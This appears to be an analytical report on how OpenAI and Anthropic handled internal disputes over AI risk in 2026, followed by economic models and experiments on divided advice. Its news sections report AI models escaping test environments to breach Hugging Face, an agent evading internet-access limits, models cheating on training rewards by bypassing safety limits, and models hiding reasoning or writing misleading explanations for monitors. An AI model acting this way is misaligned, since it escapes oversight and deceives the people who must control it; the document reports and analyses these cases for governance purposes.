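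Johnston returned to the subject in July, after two OpenAI models breached Hugging Face. He argued in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and he asked where the safeguards were. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days. They were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the breach doesn't prove that the Safety Advisory Group misjudged the older model. But it supports the Midas Project's more general worry about making a safeguard depend on an ability that nobody can measure well, since the company may recognise the ability only after an accident.

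Both sides argued in public, so their positions are clear. The Safety Advisory Group's discussion is not public, and there is no known record of any member sharing the critics' doubts.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to delaying training or release if the safeguards required for a model's abilities were not ready. The February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment. It presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and commits Anthropic to publishing its Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

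One of the people who worked on the rewrite explained it publicly, in a personal capacity. He had helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His main reason for the change was that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the top capability levels within two years. At those levels, Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone, politicians would think it deluded and rivals would take advantage.

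The evidence had also turned out differently from what he expected in 2023. The original plan assumed that tests would show when a model became dangerous, early enough for companies to prevent the harm and clearly enough to convince governments. Instead, Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from one of its models was low. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high.

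He also worried that the pledge distorted the company's judgment. If a finding of danger would force a long pause, staff have a strong reason to argue that the model falls just below the threshold. Removing the pause requirement should make it easier for them to report honestly, but their reports may then have less effect.

He thought some of the old policy had worked well. It had pushed many teams to work together on making Claude resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons, an ambitious but achievable goal. He wanted the new roadmap to include more goals like that.

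Critics objected that a promise isn't a commitment if the company can drop it when keeping it becomes expensive. Some thought Anthropic had removed the policy's central idea, and that other developers would now feel less pressure to prove their models safe. One critic disputed the premise that governments had no interest in a pause. He argued that Anthropic could help create that interest by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Another pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich if the company kept growing.

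Much of the anger came from what Anthropic's staff had apparently understood the pledge to mean. One longstanding critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to that. The man who worked on the rewrite replied that a voluntary pause had never been a central goal. The earliest descriptions of such policies allowed escape clauses in case less careful developers pulled ahead. He conceded that the original text had given too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and guessed there was some truth in the complaints, although he had seen few specifics about who promised what.

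His account is good evidence of his own reasons and weaker evidence of what the chief executive or the board thought. The critic's account of the employees is from memory and doesn't identify their departments, but it suggests that people inside Anthropic understood the same document differently for more than two years. A safety researcher who believed in the pledge might have relied on it instead of planning other precautions, while a colleague who thought the company would rewrite it in an emergency would have wanted a second plan.

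Some sceptics warned in 2023 that a company could change its policy whenever it liked. After the rewrite, a former defender of these policies conceded that the sceptics' view had held up better. The two camps mostly agreed about the danger from very capable AI but disagreed about whether one company's promise could reduce it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The July breach contradicted the assumption that a closed test environment would contain OpenAI's models. Nobody was monitoring the unreleased model when it escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

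Two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Reporters at The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next reprinted their story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

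This is the best-documented case of ignored advice in the 2026 disputes because it rests on messages from the time, not only on memories. The dispute was between employees and executives, but the Times didn't report which department the two employees worked in or which executives replied. Staff told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. If either of them answered the emails, the person who rejected the warning had a technical job too.

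The executives' reply was about the schedule. They may have thought a breakout unlikely, which would fit Pachocki's explanation, and in that case better evidence might have changed their minds. Or they may have understood the danger and accepted some risk to release on time, in which case someone else needed the power to stop the test.

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously but needs to move faster.

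Later evidence suggests that closer monitoring would have helped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI replayed the incident in October with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The company ran this test itself and already knew what had happened, so the monitors might do worse against a new kind of breakout. Still, an alarm that early would have given staff time to intervene.

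Marcus (2026) argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the ignored emails were reason enough to replace OpenAI's management. That judgment is easier in hindsight. An executive at a large AI developer presumably receives many warnings, and nobody outside knows how many others OpenAI rejected without harm. But these employees were asking the company to watch its tests more closely, not to cancel a model, and closer monitoring costs far less than a breach.

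### One team or several

At the end of July, within weeks of the breach, OpenAI reorganised the people who assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had closed its Preparedness team and assigned subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute is partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

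According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said more powerful models needed stronger safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". There is a good case for the change, because a central risk team can receive warnings that nobody acts on. Specialists who work beside a model's developers may notice problems earlier and get them fixed more easily.

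One objection to dividing the work among separate teams is that nobody in them may see all the results. The February dispute was about a combination of abilities, since OpenAI's reading required safeguards only if a model had both strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy. If different teams measure the two, somebody has to combine the results. Jain could do that, but she also has other responsibilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) also objected that the new arrangement leaves the judgment to senior people in the teams that ship the product. They may find it harder than an outsider would to delay their colleagues' work.

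Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team since February, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team and now works at its main rival, Anthropic, accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of products. An unnamed source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff. None of these accounts shows whether members of the Preparedness team opposed the change.

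OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model only days after the reorganisation, so it could still act on a warning. This is weak evidence that the new structure works, because people from the old team may have started the assessment. A better test would compare how many serious problems reached executives, and how quickly, before and after the change, but OpenAI has not published those figures.

### From pause to release to pause

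After the July breach, several critics argued that OpenAI's models had already crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Johnston agreed that a plain reading of the definition supported them, but noted that it requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

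In August the company accepted part of the critics' argument, but about a different model, Astra. It could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and paused some work on it. On 18 August it announced that it had also stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. Altman called it "a good time to slow down".

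In February, OpenAI couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, and it treated the lack of a demonstration as a reason not to require safeguards. By August, it considered being unable to rule out a dangerous ability a reason to stop. The higher threshold in August may justify the difference, since a Critical model could do far more damage. The breach between the two decisions probably also changed what the company's leaders found plausible. However, Pachocki and his colleagues insisted that the new measures were more than a reaction to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

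Anthropic reached a different conclusion in the same month. Its models had also broken into real systems during tests, but the company argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Similar incidents can lead to different plans even at companies that both say they take the danger seriously. The two companies' models and safeguards differed, so the comparison doesn't show which company was right.

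OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later it rated Astra Critical and announced a broad release, but initially limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. Limiting who can use an ability protects mainly against misuse, and much less against what a model does on its own.

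The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August did not end that second problem. OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. The company then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause with summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Either way, the new safeguards had not yet made the most capable models safe to train as usual, and OpenAI had resumed its largest run less than a month earlier.

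By the end of September OpenAI had also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. This time the tests apparently worked as intended, because OpenAI found the problem before any customer used the model. But the company had planned an October launch, so somebody there had expected the model to be safe enough. No public account seems to name the people who argued for or against the release. Technical staff may have blocked it over executives' objections, or the executives may have needed no persuading after a summer of break-ins.

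### Three dismissed researchers

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he said he had warned colleagues for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and he believed he was fired because of these warnings.

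OpenAI denied that, saying the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Constantin reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another AI safety organisation. The setting could be an ordinary privacy measure or a way to hide a leak, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show which.

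The two sides largely agreed about the danger. In a letter to the board, the Safety Advisory Group and other bodies, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed and that the whole industry needed to commit to this, according to *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* in Financial Express. The disagreement they acknowledged was about confidentiality and trust. It was also between technical staff, since Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him.

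The firings could affect the advice staff give later, whatever the reason for them. Wang thought remaining staff would conclude that raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups could cost them their jobs. OpenAI replied that it had never dismissed anyone for raising a concern and that its researchers argue about safety every day. Employees can't check who is right, and may keep their concerns to themselves to be safe. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to continue the training pause until there was independent oversight.

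### The unreleased models

In November the argument extended to whether Anthropic and OpenAI should release their strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely.

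The sources said that more capable models get better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety limits. They also said that developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but some of the newest internal models reportedly hid that reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. Before OpenAI fired him, Korbak had warned that this kind of monitoring was at risk.

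Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them.

That proposal would guard against the misuse Ruth fears, unless someone stole the model, but not against the harm Peter expects to start inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The faults the sources described are therefore a reason to be cautious when training models and using them internally, as well as when releasing them.

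Mills reported that several employees thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and that some feared executives would choose profit over safety. But she also described disagreement among the insiders, and she didn't report that all executives wanted to release the models. Altman had praised a proposal by Pachocki for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Mint simplified Mills's account by presenting her article as a division between researchers and executives over whether to continue development.

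Her sources were numerous for a news story, but a tiny part of the workforce. Even 30 employees would be about 0.2% of the roughly 16,000 people LinkedIn listed at the two companies that summer, and some sources may have worked elsewhere. Alarmed people also have more reason to speak to a reporter. The article doesn't separate Anthropic's employees from OpenAI's, or policy staff from technical staff. It is good evidence that serious alarm exists inside the companies, but not of how common it is.

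The chief executives also disagreed with one another. Altman and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, suggested that Anthropic was too willing to let AI make decisions that belong to people. Business Standard reported that Amodei called the suggestion "absurd" on 25 November. He favoured giving AI more autonomy in tasks such as driving and drug discovery, but possibly limiting it where AI helps to build its successors.

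On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying a new model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He also asked Congress to let the government halt development of models that are too powerful to contain easily, and to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Hours later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

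The employees' complaints to the press probably did not cause Anthropic's delay. Its spokesperson had already told Mills about a delay to pretraining, so the company seems to have decided on it before her article appeared. Staff may still have argued for it in private. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he said Anthropic could wait longer if its safeguards were not good enough. An employee who thinks nobody yet knows how to control such models would find little reassurance in that. In February, the man who helped rewrite Anthropic's policy thought that meeting its strictest standards might require pausing for years.

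## Theory: when a decision-maker gains from divided advice

The disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic show that executives hear conflicting advice about risk, but not whether they make better decisions because of it. Economists have studied this question more generally, using models in which a leader depends on advisers who know more than she does or can find out more. In these models, a leader can gain from disagreement because her advisers' mistakes may offset one another, and because an adviser who thinks the leader is wrong has more reason to look for evidence. She can also lose, because that adviser has more reason to hide evidence that supports her view.

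### Averaging two forecasts

Part of the case for divided advice is simple arithmetic. Suppose a chief executive asks two advisers how many months it will take for models to gain a dangerous capability, and plans around the average of their answers. For any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the estimates − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between each estimate and their average, so it measures how much the advisers disagree.

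Suppose the true time is 12 months, and the advisers answer 24 and 6. Their squared errors are 144 and 36, which average 90. Each answer is 9 months from their average of 15, so the variance is 81. The average is off by only 3 months, so its squared error is 9, which equals the advisers' average squared error minus the variance (90 − 81). If the advisers had answered 24 and 30, their average would have been 27, with a squared error of 225 (234 − 9). The chief executive would then have done better to listen only to the adviser who said 24, whose squared error is 144.

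Disagreement helps in the first case because one adviser's estimate is too late and the other's is too early, but the chief executive can't know this when she has to decide. If the true time were 30 months, the same estimates of 24 and 6 months would both be too early. Their errors would no longer offset, and their average would miss by 15 months (225 = 306 − 81), even though the advisers disagree by as much as before.

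### From a forecast to a budget

A company also has to decide what to do about a forecast, and here the average can lead to a plan that neither adviser would choose. Take an invented example. Policy staff put the chance of a misuse disaster at 8% and of a misalignment disaster at 1%. Technical staff put them at 4% and 10%. Either disaster would cost 100. Spending the whole safety budget on one risk removes 80% of it, while splitting the budget removes half of each. These are the expected losses:

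| Plan | If policy staff are right | If technical staff are right |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on misuse | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Everything on misalignment | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Split | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Policy staff would spend everything on misuse, and technical staff would spend everything on misalignment. If the chief executive thinks each group is equally likely to be right, her expected loss is 6.7 from spending everything on misuse, 7.1 from spending everything on misalignment and 5.75 from splitting the spending. Splitting remains the best plan as long as she gives the policy view between about 21% and 67% of the weight, so within that range she can choose well without settling the dispute.

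This result depends on how well the safeguards work, as well as on the probabilities. Half the budget removes 50% of a risk, and the other half would remove only another 30%. If half the budget removed just 40%, splitting would never beat both of the other plans, and the chief executive would have to choose a side. Two departments could therefore agree to keep their different forecasts and spend their time finding out what each safeguard achieves.

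The example also shows the value of evidence. If the chief executive could learn which group was right before she spent the money, her expected loss would fall from 5.75 to 4.3, the average of 2.6 and 6.0. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 1.45 to her. The calculations so far take the advisers' views as fixed, but in practice somebody has to run the study and report it honestly.

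### Paying people to take sides

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might appoint an advocate for each side instead of asking one impartial person to study both. In the model, a leader keeps the existing plan unless the evidence favours changing it in one direction. Evidence may exist for a change in either direction, and if investigators find both kinds, the two cancel out and the leader keeps the plan. Investigators can't forge evidence, but the leader can't see how hard they look and can base their rewards only on her final decision.

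An impartial investigator then has a reason to stop after searching one side. Suppose each search costs him 1 and has a 30% chance of finding evidence for a change. If he earns a reward whenever the plan changes, one search gives him a 30% chance of earning it. Searching both sides raises this only to 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because the second search might find evidence that cancels what he already has. The reward must be at least 8.3 (1 ÷ 0.12) to make the second search worthwhile. At that minimum, his expected pay is 3.5 for work that costs him 2.

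Two advocates would do the same work for less pay. Each looks for evidence on one side and is rewarded only if the plan changes in that direction, which happens 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). A reward of about 4.8 is enough to make each advocate search, so their expected pay totals 2. If the chance of finding evidence on each side were 50% or more, no reward of this kind would persuade the impartial investigator to search on both sides, but the advocates would still search.

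None of this research is about AI developers, so applying it to them is an inference. A developer might already split its budget between misuse and misalignment, and be deciding whether to spend more on one or the other. A single risk team that found strong evidence of both dangers might leave the budget unchanged, which would look to the chief executive the same as finding nothing. According to the model, she would learn more if Ruth had to argue for misuse safeguards and Peter for misalignment safeguards.

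But Ruth would then have no reason to mention the two file episodes, since they help Peter's case. Peter would need the same logs to find them himself. Advocacy inside a company therefore works best when both sides can see all the raw evidence.

The assumption that rewards depend only on the decision is also too strict for most employers. A developer can promote someone for a well-designed test even if the test doesn't change the decision. Kim (2014) allowed contracts to depend on the information an adviser provides, and still found that partisan advisers cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each side has its own advocate. Kim's finding makes the result more robust, but it concerns the cost of hiring advisers, not whether they can work together afterwards.

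### Experts who shade the truth

Sometimes the advisers know the answer, but the leader has trouble getting them to tell her. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a leader who consults two experts in turn. Both know the truth, but each wants her to choose a number somewhat higher or lower than the truth calls for, and she knows which way each one leans. The experts make claims without offering evidence, and the second hears what the first says.

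The problem already exists with one expert. Suppose the danger of a model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the expert wants the leader to act as if it were 0.1 higher than it is. If she believed his exact figures, he would add 0.1 to them, so she can't trust them. In the standard model, the most she can learn is whether the danger is above or below 0.3. She acts on 0.15 if he says it is below and on 0.65 if he says it is above. An expert who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants her to act on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he gains nothing by lying. If the bias were large enough, she couldn't believe even a rough claim like this.

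Krishna and Morgan found that adding a second expert never helps if both lean the same way. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, because the second expert has a reason to contradict the first's exaggerations, and the first expects this. Even then, the leader can't learn the whole truth if each expert speaks only once. A longer debate may reveal it, because the first expert can reply to the second's unfair objections and keep them from succeeding.

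For a developer's leadership, the model implies that which way advisers lean matters more than which department they work in. Suppose policy and technical staff both want more caution than the chief executive does, for different reasons. If she is deciding how long to delay a release, she would gain nothing by consulting both groups instead of one. She would learn more by consulting one group and a product manager who wants an early release.

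That conclusion probably goes too far, because Krishna and Morgan assume that experts know everything, which real experts don't. Two cautious advisers who have run different tests can each tell the chief executive something new. The result also depends on the chief executive making the decision herself. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a leader has to hand the task to one of two experts, and a second expert can help even if he is as biased as the first or more so. The leader prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite biases.

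### Advisers who think the leader is wrong

Ruth and Peter don't fit either model well, because they want the same thing as their chief executive but disagree about the facts. Che and Kartik (2009) modeled this kind of disagreement in *Opinions as Incentives*. Their leader and adviser would choose the same action if they knew the truth, but they start with different beliefs about it, and each knows what the other believes. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence, and is more likely to find some if he looks harder. He can hide what he finds but can't fake it. The leader then makes the decision, and both lose more the further that decision is from the truth.

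An adviser who disagrees with the leader has an extra reason to look. He expects the evidence to prove him right and to move her decision towards what he already believes. Che and Kartik write μ for the gap between their starting beliefs and ρ for the weight that both would put on new evidence. Before any evidence arrives, the adviser thinks that the leader's decision is off by μ. Afterwards they still disagree, but only by (1 − ρ)μ. With squared losses, the gain he expects from persuading her is:

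μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

Suppose the chief executive expects that models will be able to evade their monitors in 24 months. Both she and her adviser think their own estimate could easily be off by 6 months (one standard deviation), and each would move that estimate two-thirds of the way towards new evidence. The table shows how much the adviser expects to gain, in squared months, if the investigation succeeds and the chief executive sees the result.

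| Adviser's own estimate | Gain from less uncertainty | Gain from persuasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 18 months | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| 12 months | 24 | 128 | 152 |

An adviser who expects the danger in 12 months stands to gain more than six times as much from investigating as one who agrees with the chief executive. The first adviser will therefore work harder, even though he is no more skilled and cares no more about safety.

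This effort has a drawback for the chief executive when only the adviser sees the result, because he may hide it. Suppose Peter holds the 12-month view and his evidence points to 30 months. If he reveals it, she will move her estimate from 24 months to 28. He would rather she stayed at 24, which is now his own best estimate, so he is tempted to report that he found nothing. She knows this, so when he reports nothing, she suspects that he is hiding evidence for a later date. If she thinks he had an even chance of finding something, she moves her estimate to about 25 months. He then hides any evidence that points to between about 26 and 38 months. He would reveal evidence that pointed to 48 months, because it would also raise his own estimate well above 25.

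Che and Kartik call her reaction to silence a prejudicial effect. It gives Peter another reason to work hard, because he can avoid suspicion only if he has something to show her. In this example, it adds at least 28 to the 152 he already expects to gain.

If an adviser's effort were fixed, a leader would do best with one who shared her views, because he would hide nothing from her. Che and Kartik prove that when effort can vary, some disagreement is better than none. A slight difference of opinion makes the adviser work harder, and the loss from the evidence he hides is negligible by comparison. Their proof does not show that more disagreement is always better, and the loss from hidden evidence may eventually outweigh the gain from extra work.

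The result is a reason for an AI developer to hire some people who think its executives have misjudged the threat, even if those people have no special knowledge. It also suggests asking advisers for raw results, since they can hide less when the developer records every test automatically.

The gain depends on the disagreement being about facts. Che and Kartik considered an adviser who shares the leader's beliefs but wants a different decision, perhaps because he puts more weight on present-day harms. He doesn't expect the evidence to move her towards his position, so if she can see his findings, his preference gives him no extra reason to search. If he can hide his findings, he will search harder so that she doesn't suspect him of hiding something, but a small difference in preferences may still leave her worse off. A chief executive who wants her advisers to investigate should therefore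 find out whether they differ over probabilities or over values. When an adviser's beliefs and preferences both differ from the leader's in the same direction, each strengthens the effect of the other. Someone who wants more spending on misalignment and expects the evidence to justify it will search harder than someone who wants the spending but doubts that the evidence will help.

Che and Kartik's model also bears on whether safety advisers should have a veto. They found that a leader does better to keep the decision herself, because an adviser who can decide alone no longer has to persuade anyone. If Peter could set the budget, he could act on his 12-month estimate without running a test. But the leader in their model wants the decision that best fits the facts, whereas people who argue for a veto assume a chief executive who puts the company's interests first. The result therefore shows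 a drawback of a veto, but doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh it.

The paper offers little evidence that people behave this way. Che and Kartik mention a simple regression showing that US Supreme Court majority opinions tend to be longer when more judges dissent. That fits the idea that opposition makes people argue more thoroughly, but hard cases could produce both dissent and long opinions. They also suggest that a devil's advocate can provoke the same effort if the others don't know what he really thinks. If so, publicly assigning someone to object may achieve less, which is one reason to look at laboratory tests of dissent.

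### Staff who have to carry out the plan

Disagreement can also give a leader more reason to act on evidence she already has. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009), a decision-maker chooses a project and an implementer carries it out, and each has a favourite. The decision-maker has information about which project is likely to work, which the implementer may lack. If his favourite differs from hers, she has more reason to follow the evidence, and he finds her choices more credible. The drawback is that he works with less enthusiasm on projects he dislikes.

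A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two safety plans are equally likely to suit the danger, and a chief executive privately learns which one does. She chooses a plan, and an engineer carries it out. The plan's probability of success is his effort multiplied by 0.8 if the plan is suitable, or by 0.2 if it isn't. His effort equals the multiplier he expects (0.8 if he trusts her choice, 0.5 if he learns nothing from it), halved if he dislikes the plan. She values the success of her favourite plan five times as much as the success of the other. The table shows the value to her of each choice when she has learned that her favourite is unsuitable.

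| Chief executive's choice | Engineer shares her favourite | Engineer prefers the other plan |
|---|---|---|
| Her favourite | 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.40 |
| The plan that suits the danger | 0.8 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64 |

The decision-maker ignores the evidence and picks her favourite when the engineer is like-minded. He knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice and sets his effort at 0.5. If the engineer disagrees with her, she follows the evidence, because he would put too little effort into her favourite. He can then trust her choice. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, the plan has a 48% chance of success with the engineer who disagrees, up from 25% with the like-minded one.

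Dissent is less useful if the option the leader favours is usually right. If the evidence supported that option nine times in ten, the chance of success would be 55% with the like-minded engineer and 35% with the one who disagreed, because the dissenter would spend most of his time on work he disliked.

A developer's leadership could expect this benefit mainly from the people who build and run safeguards. An executive who prefers filters on biology questions because they are easy to explain to Congress may need Peter's team to make her plan work, so she has to consider whether the team will believe in it. A policy adviser who only writes a memo has less of this influence, however strongly he objects. But engineers can also use this influence to delay a safeguard that the evidence supports.

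In a related model by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, a trader picks an investment and a risk manager can refuse to approve it. This setup is closer to a release decision, although OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot veto a release.

### When divided advice stops helping

All of these benefits weaken if the advisers rely on the same mistaken source. Suppose each adviser's forecast typically misses by 12 months, so its expected squared error is 144, and nobody tends to be early or late on average. If the errors have a correlation of r, the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is:

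144 × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If each adviser's estimate has an error variance of 144, averaging two estimates with unrelated errors reduces the variance to 72. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two estimates reduces it only to about 130, and averaging a hundred still leaves it above 115. A chief executive would therefore do better with two advisers whose errors are unrelated than with a hundred who make mostly the same mistakes.

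Policy and technical staff at one company could easily make the same mistakes, because they may read the same summary of a test or belong to the same professional community. Before the Hugging Face breach, anyone at OpenAI who assumed that the test environment would stay secure made the same mistake, whichever department they worked in. Adding a department therefore does less to reduce error than adding a separate source of evidence, such as an outside laboratory that designs its own tests.

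A leader can also use divided advice to justify what she already wanted to do. Suppose the chief executive in the budget example prefers to spend on preventing misuse because filters for customers don't slow down training. If all her advisers held the technical view, she would have to overrule them, but when they are divided she can quote the policy staff. If the technical staff turn out to be right, the expected loss is 10.8, compared with 7.0 if she had split the budget.

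She can also do this earlier, when she chooses her advisers. Che and Kartik's leader picks someone who disagrees with her because she wants accurate decisions, but a leader with other aims may pick someone agreeable. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, counted top executives as independent if they joined the firm before the current chief executive took over, and found that firms with a smaller share of independent executives tended to be less profitable. By a similar standard, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has limited independence, because leadership chooses its members.

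Even an honest leader may discourage advisers by discounting surprising evidence. Che and Kartik extended their model to a leader with confirmation bias, who is more likely to ignore or misread a result the further it is from what she expects. An adviser with a very different view expects her to ignore him, so he puts less effort into searching for evidence. He also puts in less effort if she can't tell how competent he is, because she may take an unexpected finding as a sign of poor work. In both cases the leader does better with an adviser whose views are less extreme, though they found that some disagreement still helps if her bias or doubt is not too strong.

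Advisers who fear for their jobs or reputations may hide their disagreement. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2023), in *Independent versus Collective Expertise*, studied experts whose concern for their reputations gives them a reason to herd. Suppose everybody at a company believes there is a 20% chance that a new model can evade its monitors. Two advisers each run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and both tests indicate that it can. Each adviser, knowing only his own result, should put the chance at 37%. The model is still more likely to be safe than not, so an adviser who wants to look competent reports that it is safe. If both do this, the chief executive still puts the chance at 20%, whereas she would have put it at 58% if she had seen both results.

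Fear can also stop advisers from gathering information. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) considers advisers who may choose not to seek information the leader wants, partly because she could retaliate. The dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI could have had this effect on their colleagues.

A chief executive who doesn't know that her advisers are afraid can draw the wrong conclusion from their silence. In Che and Kartik's model, she is right to suspect that a silent critic has found evidence for her view. But a frightened critic may be silent because he has found evidence against it, and his silence would then make her more confident when she should be less confident.

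Rules for how people may disagree can reduce this problem. In *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, Argyres and Mui used a game-theoretic model to show that "logic-based and balanced" rules can change what members of an organisation expect to gain or lose by objecting. Such rules can bring out useful criticism while limiting objections that people raise for their own advantage. For example, a developer might require every objection to include the evidence for it and the strongest evidence against it. Peter would have to disclose the results he would rather hide, and his colleagues would find it harder to dismiss his objection as a bid for a bigger budget. The rules would protect him only if he believed the executives would follow them too.

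## Experiments: what happens when groups are made to disagree

Laboratory experiments broadly support the idea that groups decide better when their members disagree before they start talking. The gain is largest when someone already favours the right answer, and it seems to depend on the disagreement being sincere. But most participants were students who worked for an hour or two on problems researchers had designed. In the one experiment about AI risk, sceptics and worried experts spent eight weeks on their disagreement and closed only about a fifth of the gap between their views.

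### Assigning someone to object

Management researchers have tested two ways of deliberately creating disagreement. In devil's advocacy, somebody attacks a proposed plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, two sides argue for opposing plans based on opposing assumptions. A chief executive could use devil's advocacy by asking a colleague to find every weakness in Ruth's plan for filters and a larger trial. For dialectical inquiry, she could have Ruth argue for filters and Peter for live monitoring.

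In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking in the laboratory. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to explain the gain. With either conflict method, a group's recommendations were significantly better than the average of its members' individual work. The consensus groups showed no such improvement, so their meetings may have added little. This is a modest standard, though, because a group could beat its average member by finding its best member and copying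 their work.

For an AI developer, the more relevant comparison may be with the expert approach, in which leaders base decisions on staff specialists' analyses and proposals. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works roughly like this when it sends leadership a single recommendation. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* described earlier research on the two conflict methods as contradictory. Later researchers cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments as evidence that the methods improve decisions. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, Valacich and Schwenk likewise concluded that past research had shown both methods to be better than the expert approach.

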